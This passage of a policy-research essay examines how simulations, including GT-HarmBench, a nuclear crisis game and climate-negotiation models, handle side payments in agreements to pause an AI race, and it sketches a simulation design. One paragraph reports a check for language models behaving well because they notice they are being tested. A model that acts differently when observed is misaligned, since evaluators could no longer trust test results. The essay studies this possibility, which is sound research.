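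China may also have had too little time. The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence, and another person involved in the game thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. Nine months would be enough to transfer money or give access to computing power, but not to build a new industry or establish a long record of on-time payments.

Leverage can also change during a game. At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was a larger share of what remained. If the strikes destroyed half of the world's stock, a month's output that had equalled 2% of the stock would now equal 4%. An offer of new chips would then be worth more, even if governments' fear of AI had not changed.

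### A payment that exists only in the instructions

GT-HarmBench comes closest to a direct test of side payments. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to turn risks from a public database into scenarios, each modeled on one of six standard games. The largest group is 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves, and both sides chose the option that was best for the two together in 61% of scenarios overall and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas.

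The researchers then tried five interventions on six of the models by adding a short passage to each scenario. They wrote each passage in four styles, which makes 20 versions:

| Intervention | What the added passage tells the model |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will choose the cooperative action |
| Contract | The other side has signed a binding contract to do so |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that the model choose the cooperative action |
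| Penalty | The model will face a penalty if it does not |
| Side payment | The other side will pay the model if it does |

The basic version of the payment passage promises a substantial transfer, "making this option more profitable for you than any alternative". The other versions describe the payment in formal language, stress that the other side has always paid, or present the money as fair recognition for cooperating.

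Without any intervention, these six models reached the best joint outcome in 62% of scenarios. All five interventions increased that share. Contracts raised it the least, by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it the most, by 31 points, with side payments in between. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 scenarios, penalties, mediators and side payments raised the share by 14 to 18 points.

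The increase shows that models often respond to being told of a payment, but nobody in the simulation pays. A real payment would change what each side has at the end. The prisoner's dilemma from Jackson and Wilkie shows what that would mean:

| If the other player | Contributing, no payment | Contributing, with a payment of 2.1 | Not contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 2 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Does not contribute | −1 | 1.1 | 0 |

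The payment makes contributing the better choice whatever the other player does, so a player that believes the offer no longer faces a dilemma. A purely self-interested model would cooperate every time unless it doubted the offer or gave it too little weight. The benchmark thus measures how models respond to a promise of payment that would remove the dilemma if kept.

This also helps to explain why Cobben and colleagues found that side payments reduced the share of benchmark outcomes that were Nash equilibria by 5 percentage points, more than any other intervention. The drop seems to come from judging outcomes by the original payoffs, which leave out the money the models were told to expect. A real payment of this size would make cooperation the equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues suggest instead that payments may encourage models to move away from an equilibrium in order to cooperate.

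No model has to decide whether to make the offer either. The researchers write it, and they never specify the amount beyond "substantial". In the running example, the follower has to choose a figure between 4 and 44 without knowing exactly what the leader would accept, and its legislature might refuse to provide the money. A simulation with no payer leaves out these ways a payment can fail.

The scenarios are also symmetrical, like RAND's game, so neither side needs compensation for joining. Payments in GT-HarmBench reward the cooperative action, like the rewards for compliance discussed earlier, so they cannot show whether a payment would bring a reluctant leader into an agreement.

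### Why the mediator did better than the money

The mediator's 31 points are weak evidence that governments should spend less on payments and more on mediators, because in the passages a respected expert tells the model which option to choose, and the model is then scored on whether it chose that option. A real mediator would first have to work out what to recommend and persuade both governments to listen.

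Messages and contracts give the model information about what the other side will do, but in a prisoner's dilemma that information gives it no new reason to cooperate.

In the scenarios based on the game of Chicken, messages and contracts led to worse outcomes. Chicken represents a confrontation in which each side wants the other to give way, and if neither does, they crash and both suffer badly. When models read in their instructions that the other side would give way, they often pressed ahead. The share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

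Both copies of the model had received the same kind of assurance, so each expected the other to yield. The contracts in these games were false, because a side that had supposedly committed to yielding could still press ahead. Enforcing the contracts in the simulation would have prevented these crashes.

The fairest comparison is between penalties and payments, because in both cases the model is told that its own choice will affect what it gets. As with the formal compliance condition, either can deter cheating if it is large enough. The main advantage of payments is that they can make joining an agreement worthwhile, but the benchmark cannot test this because it doesn't let a model refuse to join.

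### Concessions that no model made

Payne's nuclear game included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games between them and never used any of the eight, though they sometimes calmed a crisis by reducing the violence. The mildest action they took was to return to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

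Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they believed any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules penalize concessions. Each turn, the state that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. A state that makes a minimal concession therefore loses ground even if its rival only returns to its starting position.

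One side's territorial gain is always the other's loss, so an agreement creates no territorial surplus. Both sides could preserve forces by stopping the fighting, but the number of forces left doesn't determine the winner. The models therefore had little reason to accommodate each other, and their refusal is weak evidence about what they would do in an AI agreement that made both sides better off.

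The briefings also discouraged concessions. They described one leader as anxious to project strength and the other as having staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In some scenarios, the rising power learned that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently with the same briefings. That is a good reason to think the briefings did not cause the differences between models, but it does not explain why all three refused to concede, which the shared rules and briefings could have caused.

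Threats fared badly in the same game. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and actual use, after which the rival's response was visible. The rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. The game had no comparable rewards, so it can't show whether rewards work better than penalties. Its threats were also part of a struggle over territory, whereas a penalty in an agreement applies only to a state that has broken a rule.

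In the most restrained game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Neither side had paid or promised the other anything for this restraint. Other models responded to GPT-5.2's caution with aggression, and it lost every game against them that had no deadline.

When it faced a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won 75% of its games. An agreement with a fixed end date could similarly tempt its parties to act aggressively in its last months. Payne's evidence for this is limited, because the deadlines came with different stories about the crisis, which may have caused part of the change.

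The game also included accidents that made a state's action more extreme than its leader intended. Only that state knew the escalation was accidental. This resembles a violation that no government ordered, because the other side has to guess whether the act was deliberate. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, and both times it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated.

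### Talking without being able to trade

In the simulated race between four AI companies, each company could send the others a few hundred words a year. Scores for general prosperity were higher at the end of games in which the companies used these messages more. The designers also found that a breakthrough in AI alignment led companies to be more open, while partial nationalisation led them to gather resources for themselves.

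A company cannot make a firm offer in its messages, because it has no way to transfer computing power or money. It can help others indirectly by speeding up the construction of power supplies and data centres in its own country, which makes more computing power available there. The three American companies therefore benefit from each other's construction. DeepSeek does not, so the American side cannot use construction to compensate the Chinese side.

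The companies always told the truth about their actions in these runs, which makes communication more useful than it would be between rivals that could lie. A panel of language models gave the prosperity score. Similar judgements of each company's conduct rewarded honest messages, so the panel may also have rated a world with more communication as better. The designers would need a separate measure, such as the amount of unsafe development, to show that communication had changed what happened.

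The scoring rule also affected how the players behaved. Companies bought more computing power and invested more money when the overall score gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to good conduct. If money counts towards victory in a simulation, players may value side payments for that reason alone.

The designers describe the simulation as a proof of concept and its findings as preliminary. Each game had only three turns, which is too few to tell whether an agreement would last and leaves little time for a company that breaks its word to face the consequences.

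### How much weight the human games can bear

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe recurring patterns from 43 games, a large number for a tabletop exercise. Facilitators completed a record of events for only 17 of the games. The three facilitators used these records to help them list what they remembered, then sorted their answers into groups. The study does not treat each game as a measurement, and it does not count how many agreements held or how many included a payment.

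The facilitators had also helped design the game, and they decided what happened when a team tried something new. A facilitator who thinks promises between rivals are worthless may let an agreement collapse, and later remember the collapse as a lesson. The three facilitators also shared lessons between games, so their views are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and a colleague who had not facilitated any games led the discussion.

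At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the groups came mainly from circles already interested in AI risk. The players' knowledge probably made their actions more realistic. But players who already take the danger seriously may reach a pause more easily than real governments would, and with less need for payments.

The AI Futures comparison is weaker still because it rests on only two games. A different Chinese team might have found an offer that the American team wanted. The participant's account is most useful as a source of hypotheses, and its hypothesis about leverage is specific enough to test in other exercises.

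### What repetition and wording do to language models

When Cobben and colleagues ran part of their benchmark five times, 92% of answers matched the model's most common answer to the same scenario, so chance explains little of the result. But every run used the same scenarios, so the repetition does not correct for any that were misleading.

Wording matters much more. When the researchers replaced the stories in the prisoner's dilemmas with a table of payoffs, keeping the incentives the same, the share of games with mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3% among the 14 models they could test. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% to zero. Models could therefore respond very differently to the running example depending on whether they were given a story about two governments or only the numbers.

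Results also depend on which models take part. In prisoner's dilemmas with a story, mutual cooperation ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A side payment could greatly increase a rate of 2% but can hardly improve one of 98%. Averaged over the interventions, the gain was 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Simulations in which a model plays against a copy of itself can also make agreement look easier than it is. When Cobben and colleagues paired the answers of different models in prisoner's dilemmas, the rate of mutual cooperation was 13 points lower than when each model played its copy, and it fell most for the most cooperative models. Governments differ from each other, so the lower rate is probably the better guide to how they would act.

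Models might also behave well because they realise that someone is testing them. An automated check of 2,666 records of the models' reasoning found signs of this in only 0.34%. This is somewhat reassuring, though for about half of the models only a summary of the reasoning was available.

### Do language models play as people do?

People cooperate in roughly 40–60% of prisoner's dilemmas in experiments, and the models in GT-HarmBench cooperate in 47% on average. The similarity means little, because the average combines models that almost always cooperate with models that almost never do. Few individual models come close to the human rate, and the average depends on which models are included.

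More direct comparisons are less encouraging. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared how language models and national security experts handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Newer models have since replaced these and the ones in Payne's own study, so the particular differences may have changed.

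Payne argues that simulations with language models can be a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. None of the five simulations calibrates its models' responses to side payments by making the same offer to people. Experienced negotiators might reject a payment that models accept, because they doubt a legislature will fund it or fear accepting it will look weak at home.

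Lamparth and colleagues also found that the models did not represent meaningful differences between opponents. This is a serious weakness for research on side payments, because the right offer depends on who receives it. A model that treats worried and unworried leaders alike will overpay the worried ones or fail to reach an agreement with the unworried ones.

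## How to write cooperative actions into a simulation

A simulation can test side payments only if players can offer them, fund them and default on them. One workable design adds these actions to the running example. The design specifies only what players may do and the consequences, so fixed rules, language models or people can make the decisions.

### What the programme keeps track of

| Variable | What it records | What changes it |
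|---|---|---|
| Capability | A state's computing power and research strength, in units | Its own research, and chips it gains or loses |
| Budget | Money the state can spend this round | Revenue, votes in the legislature, payments |
| Safety knowledge | How far the state can reduce the danger of its own systems | Safety research and lessons from others |
| Risk belief | The national leader's estimate of the chance and cost of catastrophe | Evidence, persuasion or a new government, unless the researcher fixes it |
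| Suspicion | The estimated chance, s, that the other side is racing in secret | Inspection reports |
| Payments owed and delivered | A running account of each | New agreements and actual deliveries |

Under a simple rule, each state's chance of winning a race equals its share of total capability, so a leader with 70 units against the follower's 30 wins with probability q = 0.7. If the leader grows to 120 units while the follower stays at 30, q rises to 0.8.

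The simulation should store the true chance of catastrophe separately from each national leader's estimate of it. If it used one number for both, a speech that frightened a leader would also raise the true chance of catastrophe.

Suspicion needs a rule for learning from inspections. With d and f again the chances of detecting a real violation and of accusing an honest state, the new estimate after a report of a violation is

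s · d / (s · d + (1 − s) · f).

With d at 0.4 and f at 0.1, one report raises a suspicion of 5% to about 17% and a suspicion of 10% to about 31%. In the earlier example with q at 0.7, the leader did better by racing once s passed 20%. The same report could therefore end the agreement if suspicion started at 10% but leave it in place if suspicion started at 5%.

### Seven actions and the order of a round

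- Offer: propose a delivery (what, how much and when) and what the other side must do in return.
- Accept: agree to the offer, which adds the delivery to the payments owed.
- Deliver: hand over all, part or none of what is due.
- Verify: inspect the other side's restraint or its deliveries.
- Suspend: withhold deliveries or resume some research for a round without ending the agreement.
- Renegotiate: reopen the terms, for instance to ask for a larger payment.
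- Leave: end the agreement and race.

```
for each round:
    update capability and budgets           # growth, votes, elections
    update risk beliefs, unless fixed
    either state may offer terms or renegotiate old ones
    if the other accepts: add the terms to payments owed
    payer deposits all, part or none of what is due
    states verify; update suspicion
    each state compares staying with racing,
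        then chooses to stay, suspend or leave
    if both stay:      release the deposit to the recipient
    if one suspends:   hold the deposit until next round
    if one leaves:     return the deposit, run the race, stop
```

A neutral third party holds the deposit, so the leader cannot take the payment and race anyway.

Researchers should also vary the timing of side payments. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2025), in *Transfers in climate action teams*, study side payments between countries that repeatedly invest in green technology. If the countries that gain most cannot commit in advance to paying, cooperation is possible under the widest range of conditions when they pay after the others have committed to their investments but before anyone knows the resulting emissions. Where paying according to emissions achieves cooperation, it requires the smallest transfers. An AI simulation could compare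 paying a state once it has shut down its training clusters with paying it after a full year of restraint.

### What each kind of delivery changes

Suppose the leader has 120 units of capability and the follower has 30, so q is 0.8.

| Delivery | Giver | Recipient | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower pays 10 in money | Budget falls by 10 | Budget rises by 10 | None, until the recipient spends it on chips or research |
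| The leader ships 15 units of computing power | Capability falls to 105 | Capability rises to 45 | q falls from 0.8 to 0.7 |
| The leader shares safety knowledge | Keeps what it knows | Its own systems' chance of catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | The overall chance falls from 0.2 to 0.18 |

Computing power has this effect only if the follower can keep it. If the 15 units stay in the leader's data centres, the leader can cut off access on the day it leaves the agreement. The programme must then calculate the value of a race using the old q of 0.8, and the loan does not reduce the leader's temptation to leave.

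Safety knowledge complicates any run that holds risk beliefs fixed, because a national leader who learns that the follower's systems have become safer should lower its estimate of p. The researcher could fix the estimate for systems without the new safety work and let the programme calculate the rest, but leaving safety knowledge out of the first runs is simpler.

### Three rounds with the risk belief fixed

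In this trace, both national leaders put p at 0.2 throughout. Suspicion is zero, and penalties are large enough to deter secret racing. To keep the arithmetic short, each state judges the agreement on the current round's terms and ignores later payments.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning, q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of racing (leader, follower) | 36, 4 | 44, −4 | 44, −4 |
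| Payment due | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Payment deposited | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the agreement (leader, follower) | 40, 40 | 50, 30 | 40, 40 |
| Leader's choice | Signs | Stays | Leaves |

In round 1, both states gain by signing, so neither needs a payment. The leader's capability then grows from 70 to 120. Racing is now worth 44 to the leader, so the follower offers it 10 a round, which is within the workable range of 4 to 44. The money reaches the third party on time, and the leader stays in the agreement because staying is worth 50 to it with the payment, more than the 44 from racing.

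In round 3, the follower's legislature has not approved the money, so the follower has delivered only 10 of the 20 it owes, and the deposit is empty. The leader would get 40 by staying and 44 by leaving, so it leaves. The follower's payoff falls from 30 in the previous round to −4 because it missed a payment of 10.

Without payments, the leader in this simulation would have left in round 2. If the second payment had arrived, the leader would have stayed in round 3 as well. These differences come entirely from the payments and whether they arrived, because no one's beliefs about risk changed.

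A more patient leader might wait for the money. If it thinks the payment will still arrive with probability a, staying is worth 40 + 10a, so it waits when a is at least 0.4. If the follower were paying the minimum of 4, the leader would wait only if it were certain the payment would arrive. Paying more than the minimum therefore also makes the leader more tolerant of delays.

### RICE-N: regions that negotiate over the climate

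Climate researchers have already built simulations in which parties negotiate before they act. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, where regions of the world negotiate over cutting emissions and then run their economies. It extends RICE, an older model of the climate and regional economies. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), RICE-N tracks atmospheric carbon and global temperature, along with each region's capital, technology, population, trade balance and negotiations. Each step covers five years.

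A computer agent controls each region and learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The agents choose how much to save, trade and cut emissions, and what tariffs to charge. Zhang and colleagues test two forms of negotiation. In one, pairs of regions exchange proposals. The other imitates climate clubs, whose members agree to cut emissions and tax imports from outsiders. Both forms significantly slowed warming and slightly reduced production compared with no negotiation. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an earlier proposal for a climate club in RICE-N, recommends tariffs that depend on the gap between an outsider's emission costs and the club's.

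An earlier version of RICE-N shows how such results can mislead. Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, found that its agreements worked by blocking forbidden choices. Each region had to carry out the largest emissions cut in any proposal it had accepted, and with 27 regions there were 54 proposals to consider. If a region accepted half of them at random, and each named one of ten levels at random, the chance of being bound to the highest level would be

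1 − 0.9^27 ≈ 94%.

The agents could therefore look highly cooperative without having learned anything. This form of negotiation performed better after one episode of training than after extensive training.

The sanctions did not work either. A tariff left the target's reward unchanged and reduced the reward of the region imposing it by up to 6.5%. Ending trade raised every region's reward. When Renting and colleagues ran all 100,000 combinations of five types of choice, they got only 100 different results for the climate and economy, because only two of the five, savings and emissions cuts, affected the results. Two of these critics later co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the newer version may have corrected some of the faults.

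Renting and colleagues examined a version without side payments, in which regions could trade but could not give each other money or technology. They recommended adding technology sharing and redistribution of wealth. Their method is also useful for checking an AI simulation. Before any player makes a choice, the researcher can enter a payment of 10 by hand and confirm that the follower's payoff falls from 40 to 30 and the leader's rises from 40 to 50.

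Renting and colleagues also object that no one can force a real state to keep an agreement, so a simulation should let states break their promises but penalize them when they do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) does this with four identical countries. Each year the countries propose cuts in methane, accept or reject each other's proposals, and then act. Without a penalty for broken promises, their combined results were worse than if all had made the same fixed effort. A low penalty improved their results, though they broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments, and a medium penalty ended the violations. With a high penalty, the countries avoided ambitious commitments.

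These findings rest on three training runs for each penalty level, but they fit the earlier point that a penalty can secure compliance without making anyone want to join. The simulation has no transfers, so it cannot show whether payments would have brought back the ambitious commitments.

### TradeWar: agreements that the simulation carries out

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates trade agreements from negotiation to delivery. Six invented countries bargain over tariffs and how much of each product to buy from each supplier. In most tests, language models control at least some of the countries. A game lasts five simulated years and updates every quarter, and the countries negotiate once a year.

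When two countries sign an agreement, the software converts it into a fixed form that lists the parties, product, amount and duration, and rejects terms that are unclear or impossible to apply. At the end of the quarter, it calculates how much each exporter can deliver. For example, if an exporter can supply 100 units but has promised 90 to one buyer and 60 to another with equal priority, the buyers receive 60 and 40. Each gets two thirds of what it expected, even though both agreements were valid.

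Each country's final score combines economic growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and how far it met its trade targets. A language model with only written instructions reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. An agent that also learned from the results of past agreements reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of agreements. But their five types of agent rank in the same order on both measures, so the agreement rate did show which agents negotiated better, though not by how much.

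TradeWar has no side payments. A country can help another by lowering a tariff or buying more from it, but money is not among the terms the programme can carry out. Kong and colleagues leave renegotiable commitments to future work. When a country delivers less than it agreed to, the cause is limited capacity. An AI simulation should also let a state withhold something it has, because the other side may react differently to a rival that cannot deliver than to one that chooses not to.

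### Payments on or off, risk beliefs fixed or free

A researcher can separate the effect of payments from that of risk beliefs by running four versions of the same simulation, with payments available or unavailable and national leaders' risk beliefs fixed or free to change.

*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) is a precedent for half of this test. It compares climate agreements with and without transfers in a formal model. Without transfers, at most three countries join. If members can pay non-members, half of all countries join, and if non-members can pay as well, full participation becomes possible. The effect of payments therefore depends on who may pay whom, so the researcher has to specify this before switching payments on.

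The running example shows why risk beliefs need their own switch. Let q be 0.8, and suppose each payment has a 90% chance of arriving. When risk beliefs are free, the leader's estimate of p moves from 0.2 to either 0.15 or 0.25, with equal chance, before it decides. The chance that the leader stays for the round is then:

| | Risk belief fixed at 0.2 | Risk belief free |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0% | 50% |
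| Payment of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Payment of 15 | 90% | 95% |

With the risk belief fixed, a payment of 10 raises the chance from 0 to 90%, and only the payment can explain the increase. Without payments, letting the risk belief vary raises the chance from 0 to 50%, which is the effect of beliefs alone.

When the risk belief is free, the payment of 10 makes no difference. A leader that puts p at 0.25 stays without it, and one that puts p at 0.15 values racing at 53 and leaves despite it. A researcher who tested payments only with free beliefs would wrongly conclude that a payment of 10 never helps. A payment of 15 is enough to keep even the less worried leader, so it adds 45 percentage points.

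If an agreement collapses in a version of the simulation with fixed risk beliefs, something other than a change in those beliefs must have caused it, such as a missed payment, rising suspicion or a change in the odds of winning. The programme should record these variables every round so that the researcher can tell which one changed.

Holding a risk belief constant is easy when players follow programmed rules, because the programme never updates it. People and language models, however, can change their minds regardless of their briefing. The researcher can ask for their risk estimates before and after each round, but discarding the games in which estimates changed could bias the results, because the collapse of an agreement may change a player's mind.

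GT-HarmBench suggests that language models may also respond to the mere mention of an offer. To check for this, a simulation could include a version in which players can offer each other a token with no value. Any improvement in that version would come from the wording rather than the payment.

Kong and colleagues use the same random events for each method they compare and then have the players swap countries. The same precautions would suit this test, with each player taking a turn as leader and a turn as follower.

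The parameters most worth varying are those that can reverse a decision, including the leader's chance of winning (q), the size and reliability of payments, the accuracy of inspections, and how much each side can take back if the agreement ends. For example, an unpaid leader leaves the agreement once q passes 0.75, so running the simulation with only one value of q would give a misleading result about whether payments are needed.

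### Checking the model against treaties

The treaty record can help researchers reject bad versions of the model. For North Korea, they would enter a freeze that the recipient can reverse, late inspections, and the actual irregular oil deliveries. If the simulated North Korea neither suspends the freeze nor starts a secret programme under any reasonable settings, the model lacks something important.

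For Ukraine, the researchers would make the surrender of warheads irreversible and divide both sides' deliveries into small parts. The two sides should usually complete the exchange, and Ukraine should not regain the warheads if a security assurance is broken years later. For the Montreal Protocol, removing either the fund or the trade ban should reduce membership, and large countries that can make their own chemicals should respond most to the loss of the fund.

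A handful of treaties cannot determine a dozen parameters, because many combinations of values would fit all of the treaties. Researchers could choose the values using two treaties and then test them on the others without further adjustment. The cases should include failures, such as the 1897 fur seal convention and the Massandra deal. A model fitted only to agreements that took effect would probably make payments look too reliable.

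### Whether more actions only add guesswork

A sceptic could object that every new action requires numbers nobody has. No one knows how likely a legislature is to fund a payment to a rival, or how much a shipment of chips would change the odds of winning a race. If ten such quantities can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations, and a researcher who wanted a particular result could probably find it among them. In the early version of RICE-N, tariffs and trade were supposed to give regions leverage over each other but did not. Neither Moll-Elsborg and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues claim that their simulations predict what real countries will do.

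But a model with only racing and pausing implicitly assumes that every payment is zero, and past treaties give good reason to doubt this.

The objection is stronger against precise results. In the four-way test, raising the payment from 10 to 15 increased its effect from zero to 45 percentage points, but nobody knows what either payment would equal in the real world, so a government should not rely on the 45-point figure. The comparison still supports the more general lesson that a payment has to be large enough for the least worried national leader likely to hold office.

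Adding many actions at once would also make it hard to tell which mattered. Kong and colleagues added the parts of their agent one at a time, and they caution that the apparent effect of the earlier parts may depend on the order. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but it takes four versions of the simulation for two features and 128 for seven.

Researchers could therefore start with money alone, which needs little more than the variables in the three-round trace. They could then add suspicion, computing power and safety knowledge, in that order, and keep each one only if it changes which agreements survive across a reasonable range of settings.
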